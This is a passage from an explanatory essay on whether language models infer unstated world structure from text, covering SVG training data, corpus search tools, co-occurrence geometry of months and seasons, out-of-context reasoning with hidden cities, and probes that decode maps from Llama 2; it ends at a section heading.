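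Budding's evidence for a common cause is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered a small part of the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers to reworded questions mostly changed too, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. She calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to reworded questions, and others changed answers about unrelated things. A later study also found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues may not have found where the fact is stored.

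Davies's tacit knowledge is different from Polanyi's. Polanyi was writing about a person who relies on things she can't list, often when using a physical skill. Davies's version requires neither a body nor awareness, and it can include knowledge that is easy to put into words. A model can have tacit knowledge, in his sense, of where the Eiffel Tower is, even though the location appears in its answers and in thousands of documents. Budding's conclusion is therefore about how a model stores a fact, not whether it inferred the fact from text that left it out. Othello-GPT is more relevant to that question, because no move list includes the colour of a disc. A comparable experiment on bicycles would alter whatever representation a model has of the pedals and check whether its repair advice and drawings changed together.

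### How much structure does prediction need?

The main gap in the argument is that good prediction may need only part of the structure behind the text. In the example of the 20 bicycle parts, any 20 numbers in the right order give all 190 comparisons correctly. A model could therefore predict every comparison and still draw the saddle three metres above the pedals, and training on those comparisons would not correct the error.

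This holds more generally. Let c be the text so far, w the next token and z a possible state of the world. The ideal prediction is

P(w | c) = Σ P(w | c, z) · P(z | c),

an average over all the states that the text so far allows, weighted by how probable each one is. If two states make every text equally likely, no amount of training can separate them. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that what people write also depends on facts, intentions and goals that don't appear in the preceding words. Even a perfect predictor can only average over these.

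Other differences affect the text, but only rarely. Suppose knowing where the chain goes helps predict one token in a million and reduces the penalty on that token by 1. The average penalty then falls by 0.000001, and a model with limited capacity may lower it more by learning something about punctuation. But a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would contain 5.9 million such tokens, which gives the model many examples to learn from. The prediction argument doesn't show whether the small average gain or the large number of examples matters more.

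A model may also piece together its predictions from many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes individual neurons with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. With thousands of such rules, a model could produce legal moves in nearly every game without learning the one general rule that a human player learns, and it might fail in unusual positions. Sutskever now stresses a weakness of this sort. In a second interview, with Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still described the training data as people's projection of the world onto text, but he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

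For drawing, the missing information is often numerical. Training on ordinary prose rewards a model somewhat for learning that a bicycle's saddle is above its pedals, but very little for learning how far above. A model is penalised most directly for wrong proportions when it has to predict texts that give the right ones, such as frame-size charts and drawing files. These are the explicit examples that the rival explanation relies on.

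## The view that models succeed because the text does state the answer

People who hold the third view reject LeCun's premise that no text explains what happens to the object on the table, whereas those who hold the second view reject his premise that a model can learn from text only what some text explains. Supporters of the third view suspect that when a model seems to know something people never write down, somebody usually has written it down. People can easily underestimate what a corpus contains because nobody can read trillions of words to check.

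### Three kinds of explicit shortcut

The simplest kind is a rare direct statement. Most adults have no reason to write that a bicycle's wheels are round, but some kinds of writing require such obvious facts. Picture books label the parts of familiar things, physics exercises cover what happens to a crate on a truck, and people who describe images for blind readers have to mention what a sighted reader would see at once. Anyone patenting a new chain guard has to describe where an ordinary chain goes. Such statements can be very rare and still appear thousands of times in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

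Another kind is a file that labels shapes with words. If a drawing file labels a shape "saddle", it gives the saddle's exact position and size, which prose almost never does.

The last kind is a near copy of the test itself, which researchers call contamination. Once someone publishes a test question, answers to it and discussions of it can enter later corpora, and developers try to remove them. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a family of models on public code and deleted source files that contained questions or solutions from several standard programming tests. They searched for matching text, ignoring differences in spacing. This works for a question with fixed wording, but a bicycle can be drawn correctly in many ways, and the search would miss a copy of a drawing with every coordinate shifted by one unit.

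### A bicycle with its parts named

The file below draws a simple bicycle. The second line is a comment, which doesn't appear in the picture, and each `id` names a shape. In a path, M moves to a point without drawing, L draws a straight line to the next point, and Z draws a line back to the start.

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 120 80" fill="none" stroke="black">
<!-- bicycle from the side, facing right -->
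<circle id="rear-wheel" cx="30" cy="55" r="18"/>
<circle id="front-wheel" cx="84" cy="55" r="18"/>
<path id="frame" d="M 30 55 L 44 30 L 76 30 L 52 58 Z M 44 30 L 52 58"/>
<path id="fork" d="M 76 30 L 84 55"/>
<path id="pedals" d="M 52 49 L 52 67 M 49 49 L 55 49 M 49 67 L 55 67"/>
<path id="chain" d="M 30 52 L 52 55 M 30 58 L 52 61"/>
<path id="saddle" d="M 44 30 L 43 25 M 38 25 L 48 25"/>
</svg>
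```

A model can learn a lot about bicycles directly from this file. The word "wheel" goes with a circle. Both circles have a radius of 18 and a centre at y = 55, so the wheels are the same size and at the same height. Their centres are 54 units apart, so the wheels don't touch. The frame starts at the centre of the rear wheel and the fork ends at the centre of the front one. The chain runs between the rear wheel and the pedals, which many of Lawson's non-cyclists got wrong. The file also gives proportions. The saddle is 33 units above the pedal axle, or about 1.8 times the radius of a wheel.

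If someone deletes the comment and the names, the picture and all the numbers stay the same. A model could still learn that lines often end at the centres of circles, and that two equal circles often appear with a certain four-sided figure. But nothing in the file would connect these shapes to the words "wheel" or "bicycle".

The connection could come from outside the file's contents. Lozhkov and colleagues, for example, put the project's name and each file's path before the code about half the time. If a developer did this with drawings, a model could learn that a file called "bicycle.svg" tends to contain two equal circles. It would still have to infer that the circles are the wheels. It could do so if files named after cars and carts also had circles near the bottom, since people write about the wheels of cars and carts too. The second view describes this kind of inference. The fewer labels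 a file has, the less of a shortcut it is, because the model must infer more to draw correctly.

### How many drawing files there are, and how many have labels

Public code collections contain plenty of SVG. *StarVector* (Rodriguez, Puri and colleagues, 2023) took 2.1 million SVG files for training from the first version of The Stack, a collection of code from GitHub. These files average 1,822 tokens each, or about 3.8 billion tokens in total. BigCode, the open research project that created The Stack, also created *commitpack*, a collection of changes that programmers made to their files. One folder in *commitpack* has at least 4 GB of SVG data.

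Developers don't always train on these files. BigCode's *The Stack v2* contains over 3 billion files in 658 languages, but Lozhkov and colleagues left 39 languages out of the part they used for training, including SVG, PostScript and several formats for three-dimensional models. They chose these after checking about a thousand file types for low-quality data with the help of fifteen volunteers. They kept a large amount of JavaScript and about 99 of 2,420 GB of web pages, both of which can contain drawings, and added Mozilla's documentation for web developers, which explains how to use SVG. Training data can therefore include some SVG even if developers exclude SVG files. Xing, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering LLMs to Understand and Generate Complex Vector Graphics*, think that models have trouble learning from drawings buried in the code of web pages, and that this is why the models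 of the time produced poor complex drawings.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many drawing files name their parts, but indirect evidence suggests that most don't. Rodriguez and colleagues used two image-captioning models to write descriptions for their files, and Xing and colleagues did much the same for about 250,000 drawings. *Compositional SVG Generation via VLM-Driven Hierarchical Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares four earlier SVG benchmarks and reports that none of them marks which shapes belong to the same part. According to *Cohort-based Semantic Labeling* (2026), charts on live websites often lack markup to tell a blind reader's software what each element represents.

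This evidence is weak because researchers need more consistent labels than programmers usually write, so a file can contain useful names without meeting their standard. Rodriguez and colleagues also deleted all comments to shorten the files, so nobody can tell from their collection how common comments were. If only 1% of their training files named their parts, that would still be 21,000 files. Someone could now do a proper count with Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, which sorts code from 224 million GitHub projects into folders by language.

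### Two meanings of "shortcut"

"Shortcut" has another meaning in machine learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use it for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned where the shapes were, not what they looked like. Similarly, a program that learns to recognise cows from pictures of cows on grass may fail to recognise one on a beach.

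In their sense, a shortcut is a rule that a model has learned, whereas an explicit shortcut is a passage or file in its training data. An explicit shortcut can lead a model to learn a shortcut. For example, a model that had memorised the bicycle file above could draw a bicycle from the side but not from the front. But a model could also learn from labelled files how a bicycle fits together, which would help it draw one from any angle. And a model that had never processed a drawing file could learn from prose that wheels usually come in pairs, and then draw a unicycle with two wheels.

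A shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues matters because it produces wrong answers in new situations. An explicit shortcut may lead to correct answers everywhere, and it matters here only because it offers a different explanation of how the model learned them.

### Searching a corpus for the answer

It used to be practically impossible to check whether anybody had ever written a particular thing. Researchers can now partly check this if a developer has released the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a reply from Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, with all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data in about four and a half seconds. The tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other and can be looked up like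 a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the corpus, keeps the most distinctive ones (about one for every 20 tokens of the reply), and shows up to ten documents for each.

In one example, Olmo correctly answered a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One step was calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found that step word for word in data from a later stage of the model's training. But the calculation is routine, so the model might have got it right without that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of a reply.

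To test LeCun's claim, a researcher could search an index like this for many wordings of "the cup moved with the table" and read the matching passages. A single clear statement would refute the claim. Finding none would prove much less, because the search matches only exact wording and the same fact can be expressed in thousands of ways.

Drawings are even harder to search for. OLMoTrace ends a match at a full stop or a line break, so it can match only one line at a time in a file with one shape per line, and the point in a number like 12.5 can also end a match. Small changes to the coordinates break up matches too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a similar problem with ordinary code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments of more than 15 tokens it scored 30 to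 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how high it ranked the true source. Short fragments are of little use for drawings, since a circle with a radius of 18 could come from a picture of almost anything. A search for near copies would have to compare the pictures themselves, or at least the relative positions of the shapes.

### What this view predicts

The third view differs from the second only if it means that models depend on passages that give the answer directly. Indirect evidence, such as novels in which waiters carry trays, can't count, because learning from it is already part of the second view. And if supporters of the third view responded to every success by saying that the answer must be somewhere in the corpus, no experiment could count against them. Defined this way, the third view leads to three predictions.

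First, a model should draw much worse if researchers retrain it on the same data without the labels, even if the shapes and all the ordinary prose remain. The second view predicts a smaller decline.

Second, a model should do badly in an unfamiliar format, such as one that a researcher invents for the test and explains in the prompt. Knowing where a chain goes would still help the model there, but having memorised lines of SVG wouldn't. The researcher would first have to check that the model can draw two circles side by side in the new format, since it might fail only because it hasn't mastered the rules. Comparing existing formats is less informative. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Scalable Vector Graphics Processing* (Malashenko, Jarsky and Efimova, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark on which models did better in TikZ and Graphviz than in SVG. Familiarity may not explain this,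 because Graphviz works out most positions itself and leaves less for the model to do.

Third, a model should fail when the task changes. Researchers have begun to test this with drawings. Someone could ask a model for a bicycle that faces the viewer, or one whose chain drives the front wheel. On the third view, the model should succeed on the ordinary bicycle but fail on these variants, which resembles LeCun's more recent prediction about the "long tail" of uncommon questions. If models could learn nothing of this kind from text, they would fail on the ordinary bicycle too.

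Showing that models draw rare objects badly would be less informative, since people also write less about rare objects. The number of examples seems to matter. Rodriguez and colleagues trained a model to convert images into SVG. It reproduced letters from fonts almost perfectly after training on more than a million of them, but its emoji were mostly wrong after training on fewer than 9,000. The researchers blame the shortage of examples, though emoji are also more complicated than letters.

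### Whether labelled examples can teach a general rule

The main reply to the third view is that a model may learn a general rule from labelled examples and then apply it to scenes that no file contains. Pairing 1,000 animals with 100 vehicles gives 100,000 combinations of an animal riding a vehicle, and a corpus is unlikely to contain more than a small fraction of them. A model that drew most of them well couldn't be copying whole scenes. It could still be putting a memorised pelican on a memorised bicycle, so the most informative details would be those that neither memorised drawing supplies, such as how the legs bend to reach the pedals.

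Labelled files might also help a model use the rest of the corpus. If a few hundred files are enough to teach it that "above" means a smaller y coordinate, it could apply this to every sentence that says one thing is above another, including sentences about objects nobody has drawn in code. The second and third views would then both be partly right, because the files would teach the model how words relate to coordinates and prose would supply most of the facts. Starting from labelled examples wouldn't show that the model had only memorised them, just as we don't conclude that a child who learns the word "wheel" from a picture book has only memorised the page.

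Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves after an opening that the researchers had left out of its training data, but it had trained on millions of games played on one small board. There are far fewer labelled drawings, and they show far more kinds of things.

Geirhos and colleagues also give a reason for doubt, which is that training data rarely determines which rule a model will learn. In their pictures of stars and moons, a network could have used the shape, the location or the number of white pixels, and it happened to use the location. They argue that larger datasets don't solve this problem, because they have systematic patterns of their own. Most drawings of bicycles show them upright and from the side. Training on these drawings rewards a model as much for learning where the circles and lines usually go on the canvas as for learning how the parts fit together. The two rules would lead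 to different drawings only if someone asked for something less usual, such as a bicycle lying on its side.

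## Whether word statistics can hold structure that no sentence states

Researchers can test whether hidden explicit examples fully explain a program's success by removing the direct answer from the data and checking whether the program still finds it. This is easiest with simple programs that learn only from co-occurrence statistics, because researchers can see and edit all the data these programs learn from.

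### A map from newspapers

Memphis is much closer to Nashville than to Chicago, so one might expect newspapers to mention it more often alongside Nashville. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether this pattern is regular enough to rebuild a map of the United States. They scored the similarity of every pair among 50 large cities by applying latent semantic analysis, the method Landauer and Dumais had used on an encyclopedia, to samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. They then placed the cities on a flat page so that similar ones were close together, and compared the positions with the real ones.

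| Source of the estimates | Correlation with longitude | Correlation with latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| New York Times | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Los Angeles Times | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Raw counts from a trillion words | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 28 students in Memphis, averaged | 0.81 | 0.83 |

All these correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but the maps made from text are poor. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the cities' positions. The students, who marked the cities from memory on a sheet with no borders, did far better.

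Newspaper reports often begin with the name of a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville could seem similar just because "Tennessee" follows both. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan used raw counts of how often two city names appeared within five words of each other in a much larger and more varied corpus, and still got a weak map. This makes the newspaper format an unlikely explanation, but the map could still come from sentences like "Oakland is across the bay from San Francisco", which state outright that two cities are close.

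The method also can't distinguish north from south, because flipping the whole country would leave every similarity unchanged. *A map of words* describes a later solution that compares each city's name with words such as "North" and "South". It largely reproduced the latitudes and longitudes of European cities.

In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021) controlled which words co-occurred and found that standard models of this kind couldn't reproduce maps without direct co-occurrence. If that were true in general, these models would depend on texts that mention two places together and be much less able to infer a location from indirect evidence. A more recent experiment with the months of the year had a different result.

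### How counts become a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation of why word statistics produce maps and similar shapes. They took the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair appeared within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. If P_i is the probability of word i and P_ij that of the pair, the normalised co-occurrence is

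M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

The product P_i P_j is how often the pair would appear by chance, so M is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance predicts. M is very close to an older measure, pointwise mutual information, which is log(P_ij / P_i P_j). For a pair that appears twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and the pointwise mutual information is 0.69. Karkada and colleagues prefer M partly because it stays between −2 and 2.

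The next step is to find the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word. Replacing each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, using that word's row of M as the weights, multiplies the whole list by a constant, the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues describe the strongest patterns in the table. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec, a standard program for making static word embeddings, approximately learns these leading eigenvectors. Each coordinate of a word's embedding is the word's entry in one eigenvector (scaled to length 1) times the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

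Karkada and colleagues then assume what they call translation symmetry, meaning that for words on a common scale of time or space, M depends only on how far apart they are. M should be about the same for April and June as for October and December, because both pairs are two months apart. This holds approximately in Wikipedia, where M falls off roughly exponentially with distance.

A case with four seasons is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the co-occurrence strength is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

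| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

This table has four eigenvectors:

| Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

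As a check, multiplying the second one by the row for spring gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8. The row for summer gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as it should.

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.2 has the same number for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The pair with eigenvalue 0.8 puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). These points lie on a circle in calendar order, with a radius of about 0.63 after scaling. The entries in the table together determine the order of the seasons, though no single entry gives it.

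The result depends on neighbouring seasons being more strongly associated than opposite ones. If writers mostly contrasted summer with winter and spring with autumn, the strengths might be 1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The last eigenvector would then have an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the pair only 0.5, so the strongest contrast would separate summer and winter from spring and autumn. What writers choose to mention can therefore distort the shape.

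### Months, years and places

For twelve months, the eigenvectors are waves around the year. In the pair that matters most, month m has the coordinates

(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

which is a circle again. The next pair goes through two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp. Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, so a short list of numbers per word preserves the circle before the finer ripples.

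Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve instead of a loop. In embeddings made from Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles are about them. For places, the leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and a weighted sum of a few of them can approximate a steady increase from south to north or west to east. This could explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes recovered latitude and longitude from language models.

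Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes for months and years both in static embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They excluded May when they computed the circle for the static embeddings, because "may" is also a common verb. In Gemma, which can use context, May appeared in its proper place when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

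Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the result for months with only 17 million words. The distance between two months explained 87% of the variation in how strongly they co-occurred. The months' actual positions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the predicted ones, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. They applied it to the chords in 371 Bach chorales and recovered the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, with a cosine of 0.98. This example is particularly clean because a sequence of chords contains no statements about music theory. Their map of the night sky, from four old astronomy books, is weaker evidence because its cosine was only 0.55 and they had deliberately chosen star guides, which tell readers where to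 look.

### Removing the direct evidence

Someone who thinks the structure comes from explicit examples could object that Wikipedia often mentions neighbouring months together, as in "from June to July". To test what happens without this evidence, Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months (including each month with itself), as if months appeared together only by chance, and left the rest of the table alone. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but they edited the table rather than the text. In the resulting embeddings, which had 1,000 numbers per word, the months other than May still formed a circle in the right order, and their similarities closely matched the co-occurrences that the researchers had removed.

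Editing the table removes less information than deleting sentences would. "Ski resorts are busiest in December and January" contributes to the counts for December with January, "ski" with December, and "ski" with January. The edit removes only the first, whereas deleting the sentence would remove all three. The circle might well survive such deletions, because many sentences that mention a single month would remain, but this test doesn't show that. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Chiang and others that provides some evidence from analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Chiang and others deleted the sentences containing a pair of words from such an analogy and found that embeddings could still complete it.

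The seasons example shows how an embedding can recover missing entries. Suppose we add four words that each belong to one season: "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski". They co-occur with the seasons, and with one another, at the original strengths of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. We then set all sixteen entries among the seasons to zero, including each season's entry with itself. The new table has eight eigenvectors, four of them with positive eigenvalues. An embedding that keeps only those four again places the seasons in a circle in the right order, with about two thirds of the original radius. The other four eigenvectors cancel the similarities between the seasons, and are needed to reproduce the table exactly. The recovery therefore depends on compression, as did the link between "gears" and "brakes" through "car", because an embedding with enough numbers per word to store every detail would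 also reproduce the zeros.

Karkada and colleagues tried something similar with real data. They recovered the order of the months using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. They could not recover it with the words "one" to "seventeen", which don't vary with the season. Adding more seasonal words improved the reconstruction faster than adding words chosen at random.

### One hidden variable and many words

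To explain this robustness, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a latent variable, like the season behind the undated messages about umbrellas and sunburn. Each word i has a time of year t_i when it is most common. At time t, its probability is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is positive near the word's peak, negative far from it and zero on average. Suppose also that, once the time of year is fixed, the appearance of one word doesn't make another more or less likely. Averaging over the year then gives

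P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · (1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) · g(u + Δ) over the year. Co-occurrence depends only on the time between the two peaks, so the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues first assumed now follows from the model.

For example, let g be a cosine wave that makes each word 50% more common than average at its peak and 50% less common half a year later. Compared with chance, two words then appear together 12.5% more often if they have the same peak, 12.5% less often if their peaks are six months apart, and equally often if their peaks are three months apart. These effects are small, but they occur across all pairs of seasonal words. The eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects the same 144 of the full table's 625 million entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly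 changes the leading eigenvectors.

The model is much simpler than real text, where many other things affect word choice. Karkada and colleagues show that the circle still emerges if words also have yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, as long as these affect co-occurrence independently of the season. They predict the shape better than its overall size. They proved their results only for static embeddings, so the theory doesn't yet explain the observed match with Gemma.

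*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that the average effect of attention over a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different words. But the paper notes that accounts like that of Karkada and colleagues describe a fixed shape, whereas a language model changes its representation of a word as it processes the surrounding text. Co-occurrence may also not be the only source of such shapes, and *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) investigates when meaningful geometry emerges without it.

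### Trees of concepts

The same approach works for categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy in which an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. They found that words co-occur more the closer they are in the hierarchy. In one small tree of living things, their fitted curve gives an M of about 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", which are one step apart, 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower".

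From this pattern they proved that the leading eigenvectors should divide the tree from the top down. The first should have the same sign for every word. The second should separate plants from animals, and the next two should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They checked this on many trees of 15 words each, and the main patterns matched the theory much better than when they shuffled the words. The match was also good in the lists of numbers that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens.

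Other researchers had argued that language models represent categories in this way because it is useful for a model to be able to change "bird" to "fish" without changing "animal". Nava and Wyart reply that word statistics alone produce roughly the same arrangement, even in a program that never uses it. A tidy arrangement therefore doesn't show that a model reasons with it. This finding is less relevant to unstated facts than the one about months, because encyclopedias and dictionaries often state that an owl is a bird.

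### An unnamed city

A language model can also answer questions about what it has inferred, which a table of word counts can't. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) used this to test whether a model can work out a fact from many training examples when none of them states it. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on 25,225 short questions and answers about the distances and compass directions between these cities and others.

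One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres, so the city lies on a circle around Santiago. A distance to Sydney narrows its location to at most two points, and a distance to a third city usually shows which is correct. To make copying from memory harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, added random errors of up to 200 kilometres, and rounded the results.

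After training, the researchers asked the model which city the code stood for, without showing it any of the distances or letting it write out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a typical local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%. On new distances of the kind used in training, GPT-3.5's typical error was about 280 kilometres and GPT-4's was about 180. GPT-4 was also much better at identifying the cities.

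Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which did no better than their baseline. They take this as evidence that the fine-tuned model had learned the city's identity during training, rather than recalling the distances and working out the city from them when asked.

In another experiment, each training example gave the result of one toss of a biased coin. Some models trained on a coin that landed on its favoured side 70% of the time, and others on a coin that did so 80% of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. When asked, all the models leaned towards 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin did so more strongly. The researchers could use this difference to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The experiment shows on a small scale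 how weak evidence can add up across a corpus, though the models' direct answers were often wrong.

The city test worked only with famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the researchers included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. It was also worse at predicting distances under 2,000 kilometres, which its training hadn't included. The model seems to have combined the distances with a strong prior that an unnamed city is well known.

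### What the model learned about the city

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what this kind of training changes inside Gemma 3 12B. They found that fine-tuning often does little more than add one fixed list of numbers to the activations, which pushes the model towards a concept it already has. Training only such a list, with the rest of the model unchanged, produced similar behaviour.

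Wang and colleagues' evidence is clearest for models that learned to prefer risky or safe choices. On the city task, fine-tuning all the layers almost completely failed, but changing a single middle layer worked to some extent for Tokyo. The list that Gemma learned was also quite different from the obvious candidate, the difference between its activations for the city's real name and for the code. Wang and colleagues therefore don't fully explain how the model identified the city. If their general explanation is right, though, the model in *Connecting the Dots* only had to connect a new name to a representation of Paris that its original training had already produced.

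Later experiments use hidden variables that seem less like puzzles. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to act as if it were from that century on other subjects too. The model had presumably learned from its original training text which names, opinions and technology go together in a given period, so the bird names were enough to indicate the date.

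### Which shortcuts these tests rule out

*Connecting the Dots* gives the stronger evidence against an explicit shortcut, because the researchers wrote all the fine-tuning examples and none of them names the hidden city. The researchers also made up the codes, so the original corpus couldn't have contained the answer. But every example came with an instruction explaining that the codes stood for real cities. This specified the kind of answer needed, and the model had already learned where Sydney and Santiago were. A model trained on text about bicycles gets no such instruction, and it has to learn the rest of the geometry from the same text.

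The test with the months uses ordinary text, but it removes less. A sentence like "December is a winter month" mentions only one month, so its contribution stays in the table. It doesn't specify how far December is from March, but a few such sentences for each month would give a rough order. Someone who thinks models learn this structure from explicit examples could argue that the circle depends on these definitions rather than on the many passages that happen to mention snow in December. Researchers could test this by also deleting the definitions from the corpus and recomputing the embeddings.

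For drawing, a bigger problem is that few hidden quantities influence as many words as the season does. The circle survives because so many words vary with the time of year. The height of a bicycle's saddle affects far fewer, and "saddle" and "pedal" may appear together simply because both are parts of a bicycle, however far apart they are. The theory of Karkada and colleagues would apply to bicycles only if parts that are closer together also co-occurred more often in text. This is easy to check by comparing how often "saddle" appears near "seat post" and near "front hub", after allowing for how common each term is. Even a clear result would give only relative positions, and a drawing also needs the right sizes and the saddle at the top.

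## Whether a map decoded from a model is more than word association

The maps that Louwerse and Zwaan made from newspapers were crude. Researchers have since decoded far better ones from large language models, and some take them as evidence that the models have learned more than word statistics. The maps could also be better simply because the models have learned more and richer associations between words.

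### Reading coordinates from Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They trained linear probes to predict the known locations or dates of places, people, works and headlines from the model's activations at the last token of each name, choosing the weights W that minimise

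‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

A holds the activations, with one row per name, and Y holds the true values. The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the names it trains on.

They scored the probes on other names using R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

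| What the probe predicts | Names | R², Llama 2 7B | R², Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
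| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The larger model did better on every dataset, and more complicated probes barely outperformed linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn more than "superficial statistics" and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim to have found a full world model, which would also have to capture how one event causes another.

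Coordinates are a poor example of unstated facts, because Wikipedia gives them for most places. The study therefore can't show that Llama 2 inferred the map from indirect evidence, but it might show how the model stores what it knows. That still matters, because a model with a real map could work out relations that nobody has written down, such as which of two villages is further north.

### The probe may supply the geography

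Gurnee and Tegmark saw a possible flaw in their method. Suppose a model has a yes-or-no feature for each country but no information about where the countries are. A probe could learn to add 62 to the latitude if the "Norway" feature is on, 0 if the "Kenya" feature is on, and likewise for other countries. The probe would then put every town in the middle of its country. The result would look like a decent map, but the geography would have come from the coordinates that the researchers used to train the probe.

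To check whether a decoded map is more than word association, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, the error was 0.07 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.16 when it had not. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space, since yes-or-no features for larger regions, such as Scandinavia, could also explain the result.

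### The same test without a language model

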